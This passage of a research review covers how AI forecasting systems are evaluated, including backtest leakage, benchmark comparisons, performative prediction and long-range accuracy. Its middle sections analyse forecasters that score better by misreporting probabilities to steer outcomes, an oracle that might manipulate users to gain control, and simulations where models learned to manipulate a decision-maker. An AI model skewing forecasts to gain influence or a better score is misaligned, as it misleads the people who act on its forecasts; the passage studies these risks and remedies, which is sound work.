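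Agentic Time Machine uses the live web instead. Whenever the forecasting model searches or opens a page, another language model checks the result. This filter is given the question, the cutoff and the correct answer, and it removes anything that is dated after the cutoff or reveals the answer. With the filter on, five models' scores on 61 questions fell from 48–69 out of 100 to 23–35.

In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught all 41 leaking pages, but it also blocked 14 of 109 safe ones. It once removed *Variety*'s predictions for the Oscar nominations because they included the film the question was about, which was later nominated. A person forecasting at the time would have read that article. Because the filter is given the answer, it may remove more correct predictions than wrong ones, which makes the questions harder than they were at the time. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a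 reviewer that is given only the page and the cutoff date.

Forecast-Dojo uses 18.8 million dated news articles. Models forecast each event as of several dates, with more articles available each time, so researchers can study how well the models update their forecasts. Ye and colleagues take each article's date from its publisher's data where possible, but a misdated article can still give a model news from after the forecast date.

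ForecastGym sends the same searches to four commercial services every two days while questions are open and saves the results, so later edits and ranking changes can't affect them. But the forecasting model can't choose its own searches, so the test measures only how well it judges the evidence it is given.

| System | Questions scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Time Machine, from Chai and colleagues | 61 from the FutureX benchmark and 80 from Polymarket | The filter cut scores by 25–37 points |
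| Forecast-Dojo, from Ye and colleagues | 230 events, with 797 forecast dates | All 12 models were behind the market; the best scored 0.546, the market 0.498 |
| ForecastGym, from Tao and colleagues | 144 | All models were behind the market; the best of the four ranked models scored 0.217, the market 0.176 |
| FABench, from Wang and colleagues | 287, of which 54 had a market price | The leading models were about level with the market |

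Forecast-Dojo's Brier scores look high because most of its questions have several possible answers, so they aren't comparable with ForecastGym's. Ye and colleagues also removed events from Forecast-Dojo if the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that later occurred. This puts the market at a disadvantage, because it drops some of the market's best forecasts and keeps any that were confidently wrong, but the market still beat every model.

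The models did better against the market on FABench, but with only 54 questions this could be luck. Half of its Polymarket questions had also attracted about $10,000 or less in total trading, and prices in such small markets may be easier to beat. Forecast-Dojo, by contrast, used only actively traded markets.

The systems also differ in how soon they can test a new model. ForecastGym ranks a model only on questions that opened after its release, which is why GPT-6.1 Sol got a score but no rank. This rule is the safest, but a new model can't be ranked until new questions resolve, as in a live test. ForecastGym still saves time for developers comparing ways to use an existing model. FABench relies on training cutoffs instead, so it could test September's models on questions from July. Wang and colleagues had to estimate the cutoff for most of the models without a published one.

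### Whether backtest rankings match live rankings

Developers can use a backtest to choose between systems if it ranks them in the same order as a live test would, even if the scores differ. Paleka and colleagues note that some flaws may affect every system equally and leave the order unchanged, but that systems may differ in how much they exploit a flaw.

The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* says it is still unknown how well replay tests agree with live performance. It cites the Agentic Time Machine paper but doesn't discuss the correlation of 0.92 that paper found between backtest scores and live scores on FutureX, a benchmark with new questions every week.

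That correlation is encouraging but weak evidence. It comes from 11 backtest runs of five methods, and repeated runs of one method share the same live score. With five independent methods, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 is about 0.2 to 0.99. Four of the five methods also use the same underlying model, GPT-5.4, so the comparison is little evidence of whether backtests rank different models correctly. The backtest and live questions also differed, and the live scores came from a single week. One week is a poor guide to the true order, since Chai and colleagues' own system ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks.

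ForecastGym doesn't compare its rankings with those from a live contest, so it doesn't settle whether the two would agree. When Tao and colleagues replaced Tavily's search results with Exa's, the new ranking of the four models had no correlation with the old one. The models' scores were close, so much of this change could be noise. But switching search services moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the gap between the best and worst models was only 0.027. A backtest that uses a different search service from the live system could easily put close competitors in the wrong order.

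A paired test would answer the question directly. Researchers would choose about twenty forecasting systems, including some that search heavily and some that don't search at all. On the same day, every system would forecast the same open questions with access to the live web. After the questions resolved, the systems would forecast them again in the backtest, with the cutoff set to the original date. Open-weight models would be best because anyone can download and keep their files, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

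The average change in each system's Brier score would show how much the backtest inflates or lowers scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores would show whether the backtest keeps the systems in the same order. With twenty systems, a correlation of 0.92 would have a much narrower confidence interval, from about 0.81 to 0.97. Researchers should also split the live questions randomly into two halves and compare the rankings from each. If those rankings correlate at only 0.8, researchers shouldn't expect a backtest with as many questions as one half to match the live rankings more closely than that.

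The backtest would be worth repeating a year later. By then, more pages would have changed or disappeared, and search rankings would reflect another year of events, so a backtest that worked after one month might no longer work.

Most of the parts for such a test exist. Bosse and colleagues' system can write 1,500 questions in a week, and Wang and colleagues plan a live leaderboard that will use the same question-writing process as their backtest. If Wang's group keeps the systems entered on the leaderboard and reruns them after the questions resolve, it could have an answer within a few months.

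## When a prediction changes its own outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the event would turn out the same way whatever the forecaster says. That is a safe assumption when forecasting a swimming record, but not when many people will read the forecast and act on it.

Some predictions are self-fulfilling, like a forecast of a bank run that makes depositors withdraw their money. Others are self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a motorway will be jammed and take another road, so the jam never forms. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads a government to impose a lockdown, which changes the number of cases. Sometimes a prediction is made in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a timely prediction that someone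 will fall ill, which is meant to help prevent the illness.

### From economic forecasts to AI oracles

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

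A yes/no question has at least one self-consistent forecast, meaning one that equals the true probability when that forecast is made, if the true probability changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range.

AI safety researchers came to this problem by studying oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers, even though it sounds safer than an AI that acts in the world. A very capable oracle might manipulate its users into giving it more control.

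Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general phenomenon its current name and brought it into machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data that developers later use to retrain it. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce leaves it unchanged, and performatively optimal if it gets the best possible score after accounting for its own effects. A stable model needn't be optimal, and this difference explains many of the problems with scoring. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for language models.

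### When honesty gets the worst score

Suppose a widely read AI forecasts whether a new payment app will reach a million users this year. People prefer apps that they expect others to use, so the forecast affects the outcome. If announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The expected Brier score is still the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability q, plus the outcome's variance, q(1 − q).

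| Announced | True probability | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. Normally a forecaster can't change the uncertainty, so it can improve its score only by narrowing the gap between its forecast and the true probability. Here, announcing 0% adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but removes 0.09 of uncertainty, because it makes the app's failure more predictable. Announcing 100% scores equally well, so the forecaster has no reason, as far as the score goes, to prefer the app's success to its failure.

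A forecaster can still end up honest if its developers train it differently. If its forecast starts at 0% and the developers reset it after each batch of similar apps to the share that succeeded, it rises to 20%, 32%, 39% and 44%, and approaches 50%. The developers treat the last batch of outcomes as fixed, so they don't reward the forecaster for changing them. This process finds the stable forecast rather than the optimal one, which a forecaster would find by working out the consequences of each possible announcement.

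### When no announcement can be correct

Boeken gives a case with no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a large outbreak has an 80% chance of happening without restrictions and a 25% chance with them, and the government imposes restrictions whenever the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 25%, and any other forecast makes it 80%, so every forecast is wrong. If developers kept resetting the forecast to the latest observed rate, it would alternate between 80% and 25% forever.

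The best available Brier score comes from announcing exactly 50%. The government then does nothing, and the outbreak has an 80% chance of happening.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a similar case in which a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is 70%, which is just low enough to deny them the care.

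The 1954 proofs don't apply to these cases because the response changes abruptly at a threshold. If the chance of restrictions instead rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%, a forecast of about 51% would be self-consistent. Real governments are probably less predictable than the one in the example, so cases where every forecast is wrong may be rare. But hospitals and schools often use fixed thresholds.

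### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters that choose the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account its influence on the outcome. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule can guarantee a self-consistent forecast. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For every such rule, there is a case with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which another forecast scores better.

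These cases aren't rare. At a self-consistent forecast p, the expected Brier score changes with the announced forecast at a rate of s(1 − 2p), where s is the number of points by which the true probability rises for each point added to the forecast. Unless s is zero or p is 50%, the forecaster can improve its score by announcing a probability that differs from the true one. The general theorem covers smooth scoring rules and assumes that the forecast's influence is also smooth and varies randomly from case to case. Under those conditions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, except possibly when it is a forecast of complete certainty.

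The error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For the Brier score on a yes/no question, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the largest value of s. If s is never above 0.2, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. If s is 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 30%, the best-scoring forecast is about 23%, and announcing it makes the true probability about 29%. Its expected score is only 0.003 better than the honest 30% forecast's, so a forecaster with little influence has little to gain from misreporting.

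On yes/no questions, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as the examiner likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But that rule must penalize the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, this approach fails, and some error proportional to the forecast's influence is unavoidable in the worst case.

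In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the distance between two forecasts that differ by 7 percentage points on each of two outcomes. In these simulations, the forecast's influence on the outcome was linear and its strength was random, so the results can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be in practice.

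In the same paper's bank-run example, where the forecaster has strong influence, the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But under the paper's formula, the best-scoring announcement is a 100% chance of a run, which makes a run about 95% likely and gives an expected score of 0.054. Anyone looking only at the scores would think a forecaster who announced 100% was the best.

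### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small, random share of the forecasts from everyone and having an automated system score only those against what happened. When people do read a forecast, the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

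One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit when the prediction was hidden. When it was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company that would make 6 on its own, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the actual profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction is 10.5, because publishing it would make the actual profit 10.5.

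So this method removes the incentive to manipulate people, but its forecasts are wrong once people act on them. For warnings, readers often want this kind of forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want self-defeating predictions. In the epidemic example, a government needs to know that there is an 80% chance of an outbreak if it does nothing. An investor who wants to know next year's profits has less use for a forecast of what they would be if nobody saw the forecast.

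The method also has practical drawbacks. If organisers hide one forecast in a hundred, they need a hundred times as many questions to get the same number of scores as they would if they scored every forecast. They cannot use the hidden forecasts, including any that would have prevented harm. They also can't replace a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict how people will respond to the second one's answer.

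### Forecasts for each possible response

Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that readers might take. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would say 80% without restrictions and 25% with them. Both figures stay correct whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves when this works. The forecast must affect the event only through the actions listed in the question. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the figure for "no restrictions" again depends on the announcement. The question would then have to cover voluntary caution as well as government policy.

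Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, scoring it is difficult because only one of the actions happens. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor picks B, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tries A, so the false figure never counts against the forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules can't rule out such incentives in general.

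They suggest two ways round this. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The examiner then has to put a number on how good each outcome is, which is hard for many important decisions.

The other approach is to remove uncertainty from the score. In the payment app example, the honest forecast did badly only because of the term q(1 − q). If an examiner could estimate that term and subtract it, only the squared gap would remain, and the honest forecast would score best. This requires at least two comparable cases for each action taken, and many more for a precise result, so it could work for daily traffic forecasts but not for a single election.

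Conditional forecasts also depend on a skill in which, as Alexander noted, AI systems are still unproven.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson shows that two or more forecasters can solve the treatment problem if they compete for a fixed total score. Each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. Steering the doctor towards the more predictable treatment raises every forecaster's accuracy score equally, so none of them gains from it.

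Suppose both forecasters say that treatment A cures only 20% of patients. If one switches to the true figure of 50%, the doctor, who goes by the most favourable forecast for each treatment, picks A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score of 0.25 then beats the other's 0.34 by 0.09, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing its answer alone, the decision-maker picks the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. He also proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that result without treating some outcomes as better than others.

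The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real systems know different things, and as Spiro found, they can also share the same mistakes. If both forecasters sincerely believe that treatment A is useless, competition won't correct them. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, someone asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster could still influence what they order.

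Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Under ordinary scoring, models became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all the actions kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

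In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. One version of zero-sum training, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. This is encouraging, but the competitors were copies of one model in a very small artificial world, so the results don't show that competition would keep large, independently built systems honest.

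### Why a valid forecast can be useless

Perdomo shows that, under broad conditions, a forecaster can learn to make valid predictions even when it doesn't know how they affect people. His method makes predictions for one case after another and adjusts them to cancel the errors so far, both overall and within groups chosen in advance. For each new case, it then picks one of its earlier prediction rules at random. The average errors shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. The method works even when people's responses change abruptly at a threshold.

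The forecaster still needs many cases from the same process, and each prediction must not affect the outcomes of other cases. Forecasts of heart disease in individual patients could meet these conditions, but a forecast of one country's next recession doesn't.

Predictions are valid here if they match the outcomes on average. Perdomo gives an example in which valid predictions are almost useless. Suppose that announcing any probability up to 50% makes the true probability one percentage point higher than the announcement, and that announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and very slightly more than 50% is right on average, because half the events happen. These forecasts don't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't, and their expected Brier score is 0.25. Announcing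 0% every time would make the true probability 1% and give an expected score of 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that good predictions should steer events. That makes sense when everyone agrees on the direction, as with preventing heart disease. But announcing 100% every time would also score 0.01, and would make the event 99% likely. Steering can earn the same score whether it leaves the population healthy or sick, so someone has to choose the direction on other grounds.

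### Evidence that forecasts change what people do

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people a forecast for an imaginary US Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average, while those who saw the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6% of the vote. A correct probability can therefore leave readers with a wrong idea of how close the race is.

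The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Each player started with $15, and voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before each of the five rounds, they saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

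Because the forecasts were random, the experiment is good evidence that they caused the change in the game. It is weaker evidence about real elections, where people also vote out of duty or habit. Lower turnout can change the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, the researchers found no sign that players on the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They argue that real forecasts could still affect the sides unevenly, because their audiences in 2016 leaned left.

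Other researchers dispute how much the results mean for real elections. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) discusses studies by Urminsky and Shen, who also found that probabilities give people an exaggerated idea of the leader's margin, but found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (854 participants, p = 0.13). One of the voting game's researchers replied that 93% of people in that team's own survey said they would vote, which leaves little room to detect an effect until voting has a cost. Gelman is sceptical that small interventions have large effects, but notes that a small effect could decide a close election. That seems right, and neither set of studies is large enough to rule out an effect that small.

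Forecasts may also move markets. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The forecast was a mistake, so traders who followed it weren't responding to better information. But some traders may have misread the same vote counts on their own, and data from one evening isn't enough to tell whether the forecast moved the markets.

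These studies measured responses to statistical models and invented forecasts, not to modern AI forecasters. There is much less evidence on AI. Neither Spiro's small test on Metaculus questions nor the evaluations covered by the 2026 survey of forecasting agents established an effect. The lack of good measurements is serious because more than a billion people now use AI, and many presumably ask it about the future.

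### Having influence and seeking it

A forecaster can have a great deal of influence without seeking it. For example, a traffic app changes which roads people take even if its developers trained it only to extrapolate from past journeys. A forecaster seeks influence when it chooses a forecast partly for the effect it will have. In the payment app example, the forecaster announces 0% because that makes failure more likely.

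Ordinary training on past events doesn't reward this, because nothing a model says now can change them. Hudson lists four ways in which it could arise anyway:

- The model may search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score, including any improvement that comes from its own influence.
- Developers or customers may keep choosing the systems with the best records, and some of those records may be good because the systems made events more predictable.
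- A model that learned to score well on past events may carry on pursuing good scores in a setting where it can affect the outcome.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of a network's parameters.

These are possibilities, not observations of current systems. The second seems the most likely to happen by accident, since it doesn't require a model to account for its own influence. If several banks used different systems to forecast defaults and denied help to borrowers rated as high risk, a system that overestimated risk could cause some of the defaults it predicted. Its record might then look better than that of a system with less biased forecasts.

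An honest forecaster should take the public's reaction into account, so a model that changes its forecasts when it knows they will be public isn't necessarily seeking influence. In the payment app example, it should announce 50% even if the app's chance would be 40% without any announcement. A forecast is suspicious if it differs from the true probability that results from announcing it, in a direction that makes the event more predictable. This check would miss a preference for the more harmful of two self-consistent forecasts, as in the bank-run example.

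### Testing forecasts that people act on

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid these problems by asking questions that the forecasts are unlikely to affect. A bot's private answer about Nepal's elections or Airbus deliveries probably has no effect on either. Short horizons also help, because they leave people less time to react to a forecast. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters kept their horizons short so that changes in public health policy would have little effect on the results.

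This makes tournament scores easier to interpret, but they are very weak evidence of whether a system's forecasts would stay accurate, or do any good, once governments and companies relied on them. A backtest can't show this either, because the events have already happened.

A randomised trial could measure how much forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a delivery company has an AI system forecast whether each shipment will arrive late. Managers at a randomly chosen half of its depots see the forecasts and can act on them. At the other half, the system makes forecasts that nobody sees, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. Assigning whole depots to each group prevents managers from moving staff from shipments without a visible forecast to those with one. Hiding the forecasts would be acceptable because late deliveries do little harm.

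The difference in late deliveries between the two groups would measure the forecasts' influence. If 30% of shipments are normally late and showing managers the forecasts reduces this to 25%, detecting the change reliably would take about 1,250 independent shipments in each group, and more in practice because shipments from the same depot tend to be late together. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes in each group would show whether a system that is accurate when its forecasts are hidden stays accurate when managers respond to them.

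To test for influence-seeking, the company could train two copies of the system, rewarding one only for the accuracy of forecasts hidden from managers and the other for the accuracy of forecasts that managers had acted on. If the second copy got better Brier scores while more shipments arrived late, or while its stated probabilities drifted away from the true rates, it would probably have learned to make deliveries predictable instead of predicting them well. The company should judge both copies by the number of late shipments as well as by their scores.

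## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

The contests between people and AI mostly use questions that resolve within a year. Governments and companies also want to know about events ten or twenty years away, such as whether a neighbouring country will get nuclear weapons. Forecasts should get less accurate further into the future, because more can happen before the questions resolve. Measuring this decline is hard because few people wrote down probabilities decades ago, and people ask different questions about the distant future than about next month.

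### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) describes Luke Muehlhauser's search for past forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. He learned little from the forecasts he found.

Many forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast was that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two available sources give different figures, and one of them counts only people aged 15 and over.

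Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Most exercises also had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study that aimed to grade at least 400 old forecasts, treating each as a guess about when something would first happen. One 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

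### From one year to five

Tetlock's projects avoid most of these problems. His earlier study of political experts compared forecasts for the next one or two years with forecasts mostly for three to five years ahead. According to the figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the typical gap between the experts' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to about 16, and the share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Non-experts became slightly better calibrated at the longer horizons.

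The experts' accuracy was not far above chance at short horizons and declined only a little at longer ones, though Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out".

The Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, measured how well people distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. This suggests that accuracy declines slowly for the best forecasters. But most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so the 375-day results must come from a minority of long-running questions, which may not have been typical.

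### From five years to 25

In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people about a similar list and added 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

People counted as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. There were four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine experts on borders. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries, such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious.

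| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Brier score of base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

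The base-rate rule in this table assigns every case a probability equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule is more impressive than it looks.

On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 over the three horizons and the non-experts 0.057. At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092.

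Errors also grew about 2.5 times faster on borders, by 0.005 Brier points a year compared with 0.002 on the other subject. Because both figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7, but the difference is probably real. Between 5 and 25 years, the base-rate rule got worse by 0.08 on both subjects, so a faster rise in the number of events can't explain why people got worse so much faster on borders.

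Brier scores can get worse at longer horizons even when forecasters are still just as good at telling which events will happen. The gap between the experts' average forecast for countries that went nuclear and for those that didn't was 55 points at five years, 58 at ten and 63 at 25. Their scores got worse mainly because more countries had gone nuclear by then, which left more room for error. Forecasters did become worse at telling which borders would change, as the same gap fell from 31 points at ten years to 23 at 25 for experts, and from 39 to 27 for non-experts.

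Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the causes of border changes. A weapons programme also takes years and is hard to hide completely, so a specialist in 1997 could already see signs of what would happen in 2006.

### How much weight the 25-year results can bear

Only three countries on the nuclear list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Because the researchers asked about two of them in both years, these three count as five events among 42 questions. A forecaster who gave high probabilities to South Asia and North Korea and low ones everywhere else would have scored very well. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as independent evidence, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than three countries can justify.

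The researchers checked whether the experts' lead depended on how history turned out. If Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, the lead would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran, it would have shrunk from about 0.03 to 0.02.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and people had about a minute for each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who believed the risk was 4% had to choose between 0% and 10%. Rounding 4% down to zero adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but we then can't tell whether people could distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.1% one.

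Even so, the study shows that some people can beat a base rate at 25 years on some subjects. It can't show how common such subjects are, because the researchers picked ones that gave forecasters a good chance.

The study also shows how people stretch a short forecast into a long one. If the risk is constant and independent from one period to the next, the chance of an event over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ,

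where f is the chance in one period. A 10% chance in five years becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. People raised their forecasts with time, and this formula fitted their answers better than simply adding up the risks. But most forecasts that started at 10% or higher rose more slowly than the formula implies.

Forecasters who raise their probability only slightly for a longer horizon may be making a mistake, since people tend to stay too close to their first number. The small increase can also be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster says 10% for a shorter horizon because there is a one in ten chance that a government has a secret weapons programme that is nearly finished. If the risk stays low without such a programme, the 25-year figure should be only a little above 10%.

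Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average did slightly better than a more complex method designed to combine forecasters' private information. The researchers think this may be because most of the disagreement at 25 years was random error, which averaging removes.

### When distant forecasts score better

Larger collections of forecasts seem to contradict this. In a 2021 analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon examined 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists, and found that the most distant forecasts had the best scores.

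| Horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

Forecasts on the distant questions probably scored better because those questions were easier. It would be strange if people could predict 2030 more accurately than next month. The following invented example has 100 questions at each horizon.

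| Horizon | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20, averaging 0.04 | 80, averaging 0.20 | 0.168 |
| Over 5 years | 70, averaging 0.08 | 30, averaging 0.24 | 0.128 |

Forecasts on both easy and hard questions get worse by 0.04 as the horizon lengthens, but the overall average improves because most of the distant questions are easy. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

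Dillon's figures fit this explanation. He calculated the score that perfectly calibrated forecasters would have received with the same stated probabilities. That score fell from 0.138 on questions under one year to 0.118 on questions beyond five years, which accounts for 0.020 of the 0.022 improvement. So forecasters gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions, as they would if the answers seemed more obvious, and their calibration hardly changed.

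In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav tested the explanation more directly by comparing forecasts on the same question. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasts made closer to the resolution were generally more accurate. When niplav compared different questions on PredictionBook, those that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores, but this comparison doesn't control for differences between the questions, which also affect accuracy.

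Metaculus's combined forecasts didn't show the paradox in Rethink Priorities' data. Their average Brier score was 0.151 for horizons under one year and about 0.17 for longer ones. Metaculus has stricter rules for writing and resolving questions than PredictionBook, where anyone could judge an answer. But the Metaculus data covered only 798 questions, few with long horizons.

### Expected events that didn't happen

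On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a simple correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using people who had made at least 25 forecasts. The correction lowers a 70% forecast to 64% if the horizon is under a year, and to 49% if it is over five years. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because the corrected long-range forecasts still weren't well calibrated on the other half of the data.

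He thinks people may neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether something new will happen, and usually it doesn't. People may also be reluctant to give a very low probability to a plausible story about 2030.

Part of the pattern may come from measuring the horizon to the date a question actually resolved. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same risk each year. It has a 29% chance of happening in the first five years and a 21% chance in the next five. Among many such questions, those that take more than five years to resolve include every failure but only the late successes, so just 29% of them resolve Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 50% would seem to have greatly overestimated the chance on these questions.

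This can't explain everything, because PredictionBook forecasts that resolved within a year were also slightly too high. But it is a good reason to sort forecasts by their original deadline.

Tetlock and colleagues scored every question at fixed dates, which avoids the problem. At a 25-year horizon, people's forecasts were about 6 points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on borders. Lowering every distant forecast would therefore have improved accuracy on nuclear weapons but reduced it on borders.

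### Estimating when forecasts become useless

Researchers sometimes fit a curve to scores at several horizons and extend it until forecasts are no better than guessing. Tetlock and colleagues used the curve

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^−β),

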